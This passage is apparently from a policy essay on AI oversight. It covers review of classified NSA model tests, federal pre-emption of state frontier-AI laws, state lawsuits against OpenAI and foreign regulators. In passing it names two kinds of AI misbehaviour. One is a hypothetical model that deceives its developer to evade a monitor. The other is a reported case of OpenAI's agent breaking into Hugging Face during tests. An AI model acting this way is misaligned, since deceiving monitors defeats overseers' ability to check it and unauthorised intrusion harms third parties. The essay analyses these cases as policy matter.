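Britain has a useful precedent for examining secret evidence without becoming part of the agency that holds it. In 2016 David Anderson, a barrister who reviewed terrorism laws for the government, examined whether the intelligence agencies needed powers to collect data in bulk. His small team included a technical expert, a former investigator and another barrister, all with security clearance. They reviewed about 60 case studies and the underlying documents. Anderson publicly concluded that the agencies had proved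 they needed three of the four powers, but had not yet proved they needed the fourth, bulk hacking. However, the agencies supplied the cases, so he could have missed failures they preferred not to mention.

A reviewer of classified AI tests would need more than Anderson had. The NSA should have to provide the models, the test questions and the raw results, including results it discarded. The reviewer should also have secure computers and enough testers to repeat some tests, because relying only on reports would repeat the mistake of the judges who trusted MI5.

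The reviewer's access to secrets must not depend on the agency's goodwill. American courts rarely second-guess a decision to revoke a clearance, so an official could end an awkward review by revoking the reviewer's. Federal judges and members of Congress can see secrets because of the office they hold. A statute could give the reviewer access in the same way, although a president might contest it.

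The developer should also be heard. The FISC hears only the government because a target must not learn about the surveillance, but a developer already knows that the NSA is testing its model. Its engineers with security clearances could see the model's results and dispute them without seeing the questions. An outside lawyer could argue that the agency has been too lenient, since neither the developer nor an official friendly to it would do so.

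Suppose the NSA finds that a start-up's model exceeds the secret threshold and a larger rival's does not. The reviewer runs both models on 40 of the 200 test tasks, chosen at random. If the rival's model completes as many as the start-up's, the NSA must explain in writing within a week why its findings differed. The reviewer then publishes how many models the NSA tested, how many exceeded the threshold, how long each review took and how often the reviewer disagreed with the NSA. These figures would not help an attacker, and the reviewer should be able to publish them without the NSA's permission, given what happened to the March ruling.

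If the NSA withholds a file, the reviewer needs a quick way to challenge the refusal. Congress could let the reviewer ask the FISC to order the agency to hand the file over, since the court's judges already have secure premises and can appoint outside lawyers.

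## Overlapping authority: states, countries and federal law

Most of the American checks described so far are federal, so an administration with a friendly Congress can weaken several of them at once. The states have their own legislatures, courts and attorneys general, who are the states' chief law officers. Voters elect 43 of the 50 attorneys general, and the president cannot dismiss any of them.

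Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Congress can also displace state laws on a whole subject, which is called pre-emption. Much of the American argument about AI oversight concerns how much state law Congress should displace, and whether a president can do it without Congress.

### What a second government can fix

In 2001 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating Wall Street analysts who publicly recommended shares they mocked in private emails. The SEC had done little about them. Spitzer used a state law from 1921, and by 2003 federal regulators had joined him in a $1.4 billion settlement with ten firms.

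In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates nationally chartered banks and is funded by their fees, exempted those banks from most state laws against predatory lending. Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White found in 2012 that, after the exemption, some kinds of mortgage from these banks became riskier in states with strong laws. Many of the worst lenders were not national banks, so the exemption was at most a modest cause of the financial crisis.

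A second government is better at filling gaps in the first's oversight than at undoing its overreach. California can sue a company that the Commerce Department has left alone, but it could not have turned Claude Fable 5 back on in June. It could only have gone to court or kept buying from Anthropic. States therefore complement judges, who are better at stopping overreach.

States can also misuse their powers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

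### State frontier laws and the president's order

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar publication and reporting requirements from January. Developers have 15 days to file most reports in California and will have 72 hours in New York. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

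On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress, through an order of 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

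The task force's legal arguments are fairly weak. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the task force planned to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations. But there is very little federal regulation of frontier models for a state law to conflict with. In 2023, the Supreme Court also upheld a California law on the sale of pork, even though nearly all the pigs were in other states. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) notes that Congress itself displaced state rules on airlines and car emissions, whereas this order relies on lawsuits and coordination within the executive branch.

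Legal pressure led Colorado to replace its law against algorithmic discrimination before any court had ruled on it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state over the law, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex. If true, that would be a proper reason for federal intervention. Colorado replaced the law in May. The privacy group EPIC complains that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

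The White House told the Republican leader of Utah's senate that a state frontier AI bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce the bill.

### Floor and ceiling

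Federal law can set a minimum standard (a floor), which states may exceed, or a maximum (a ceiling), which overrides stricter state rules.

Suppose a large developer operates in both New York and California. On Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that its model has deceived it to evade a monitor, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose also that Congress has passed a law requiring developers to report such incidents within seven days.

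| | Report to New York | Report to California | Report to Washington |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No federal law | 4 March | 16 March | None |
| Federal ceiling | None | None | 8 March |
| Federal floor | 4 March | None | 8 March |

This company must file one more report under the floor than under the ceiling. If Congress had set a deadline of 48 hours, federal law would also override New York's rule, and the two designs would have the same result. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues for roughly this approach and wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. But a state could pass a stricter rule the next year, so a floor never guarantees uniformity.

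The two designs differ most when the federal government does not enforce its own rule. If the company reports to nobody and the Commerce Department takes no action, New York can still seek a fine under a federal floor, but not under a federal ceiling, because the company has broken no New York rule.

Under a federal floor, someone also has to decide which law is stricter. SB 53 requires the theft of a model's weights to be reported only if someone dies or is injured, while the FRONTIER Act would require any theft to be reported. But SB 53 also requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and Congress should specify which.

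The trade association CCIA estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general. States passed 131 of these in 2025, and very few concern frontier models. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument, which is that rules can conflict. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Unlike duplicate reporting requirements, contradictory laws are impossible to comply with in full.

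Duplicate reporting is easy to reduce. SB 53 lets California accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict. Congress could also limit the number of different sets of rules, as it did for cars. The Clean Air Act lets California seek federal permission to set stricter emission standards, which other states may copy, so manufacturers face at most two standards. That arrangement depends on continued federal support, though, and in June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled three of California's permissions.

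### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. States would have kept their general laws and their authority over models already in use. The freeze was opposed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, and Fiefia later called three years "a lifetime in AI". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption clause made it worse than no law.

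The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed in July, covers fewer subjects, but its pre-emption clause has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their laws protecting children and their rules for businesses that use AI.

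The bill would still give states a role in enforcement. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, with no daily multiple. The bill is a good compromise because companies would face one set of rules, which states could enforce even if the Commerce Department did not.

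The bill's ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while developers would have up to a year to publish the safety frameworks that the bill requires. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, an evaluation institute that otherwise praised the bill asked Congress to keep state laws in place until their replacements are ready.

A company could also escape both federal and state rules. The federal duties apply only above certain thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending, which an under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary could raise but not lower. The ban on state rules, however, protects every AI developer. If the under secretary raised the thresholds to help a friendly company, that company would have no federal duties under the bill, and the states could not impose their own rules in their place. The bill requires the thresholds to cover developers whose work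 presents catastrophic risk, so someone could challenge such a change in court, but only if the court accepted that the change had harmed them.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of her revised bill, which would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal law, as the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would. She had not published the new text by the end of the month. The Democratic House may well pass a bill in 2027 that sets a federal minimum and lets states go further, but Trump would have to sign it, and in March his White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

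### Attorneys general against OpenAI

State attorneys general don't need an AI statute, because they can use ordinary laws against deceptive selling. Even the FRONTIER Act's ceiling would leave those laws in place. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI admitted that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general (2026), all Republicans, wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to stop the tests that led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

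On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide and violence. Iowa and Nebraska also cite the Hugging Face break-in. The states want fines and changes to the product. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) says they also want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. Arkansas also wants OpenAI to stop testing advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

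OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, though "no system is perfect". Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the company also offered to work with states on realistic industry-wide policies. OpenAI said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing comparable to the July break-in. Some of the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. No court has ruled on the claims.

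Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued were Republicans, even though the Republican White House opposes state AI rules. But the suits are not eight independent judgements, since the states share the same counsel and the complaints contain large identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas in November, so new officials will decide whether to continue those two cases.

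The request about self-improving models shows the limits of this method. There is no agreed test of whether a model shares human values, so eight state judges could each apply a different one. Fines for misleading advertising are much closer to what these courts normally do.

### Failing gracefully

Asterisk argues that AI law should degrade gracefully, like an aircraft that can still land after losing an engine. A law should work reasonably well whoever is in office, including people its drafters would never have trusted with it. Asterisk's example of a brittle design is Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in the first week of his second term. It recommends putting powers in statutes instead of executive orders, and spreading them among Congress, courts and the states.

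Asterisk proposes a federally funded network of technical experts to help state attorneys general and courts, since most attorneys general lack the staff to evaluate AI products. But it would put the network at the FTC, whose members the president can now dismiss at will. In July the FTC also proposed a policy statement that treats state laws like Colorado's as pre-empted wherever they conflict with federal regulation. A fund that the states run jointly would be safer, although Congress could still stop paying for it.

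Asterisk admits that divided authority can delay good policy and that some state experiments will be unwise. The White House's framework, which favors federal pre-emption, calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. State officials usually cannot see classified evidence about a weapon, and a foreign government cannot negotiate with 50 states. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

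There is a strong case against letting every state halt models. If each of 50 states independently had a 1% chance of wrongly halting a safe model, there would be almost a 40% chance that at least one would do so. A Californian order could also have effects far beyond California, because several of the leading developers are based there. The case against state laws on incident reports, whistleblowers or deceptive advertising is weak, because a second government asking for the same report does not delay a federal order. Congress could reserve halt orders for one federal official and leave those other powers with both levels of government.

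### Overseers in other countries

A foreign regulator can constrain an American company mainly by controlling access to the regulator's home market. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check for Italians and a form Europeans could use to object to the use of their data for training. Changes made for one market can help people elsewhere, since a developer that tests a model's safety to meet EU rules also learns about the model it sells in the United States.

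A company can also leave an overseer's market, or ignore the overseer if it has no assets there to seize. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, had no office in the EU. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, after fines from other European regulators had failed to change its behaviour. A large AI developer would find EU law harder to ignore because it has European customers and staff to lose. But if it uses a dangerous model only inside its American offices, the EU has no product to take off the market.
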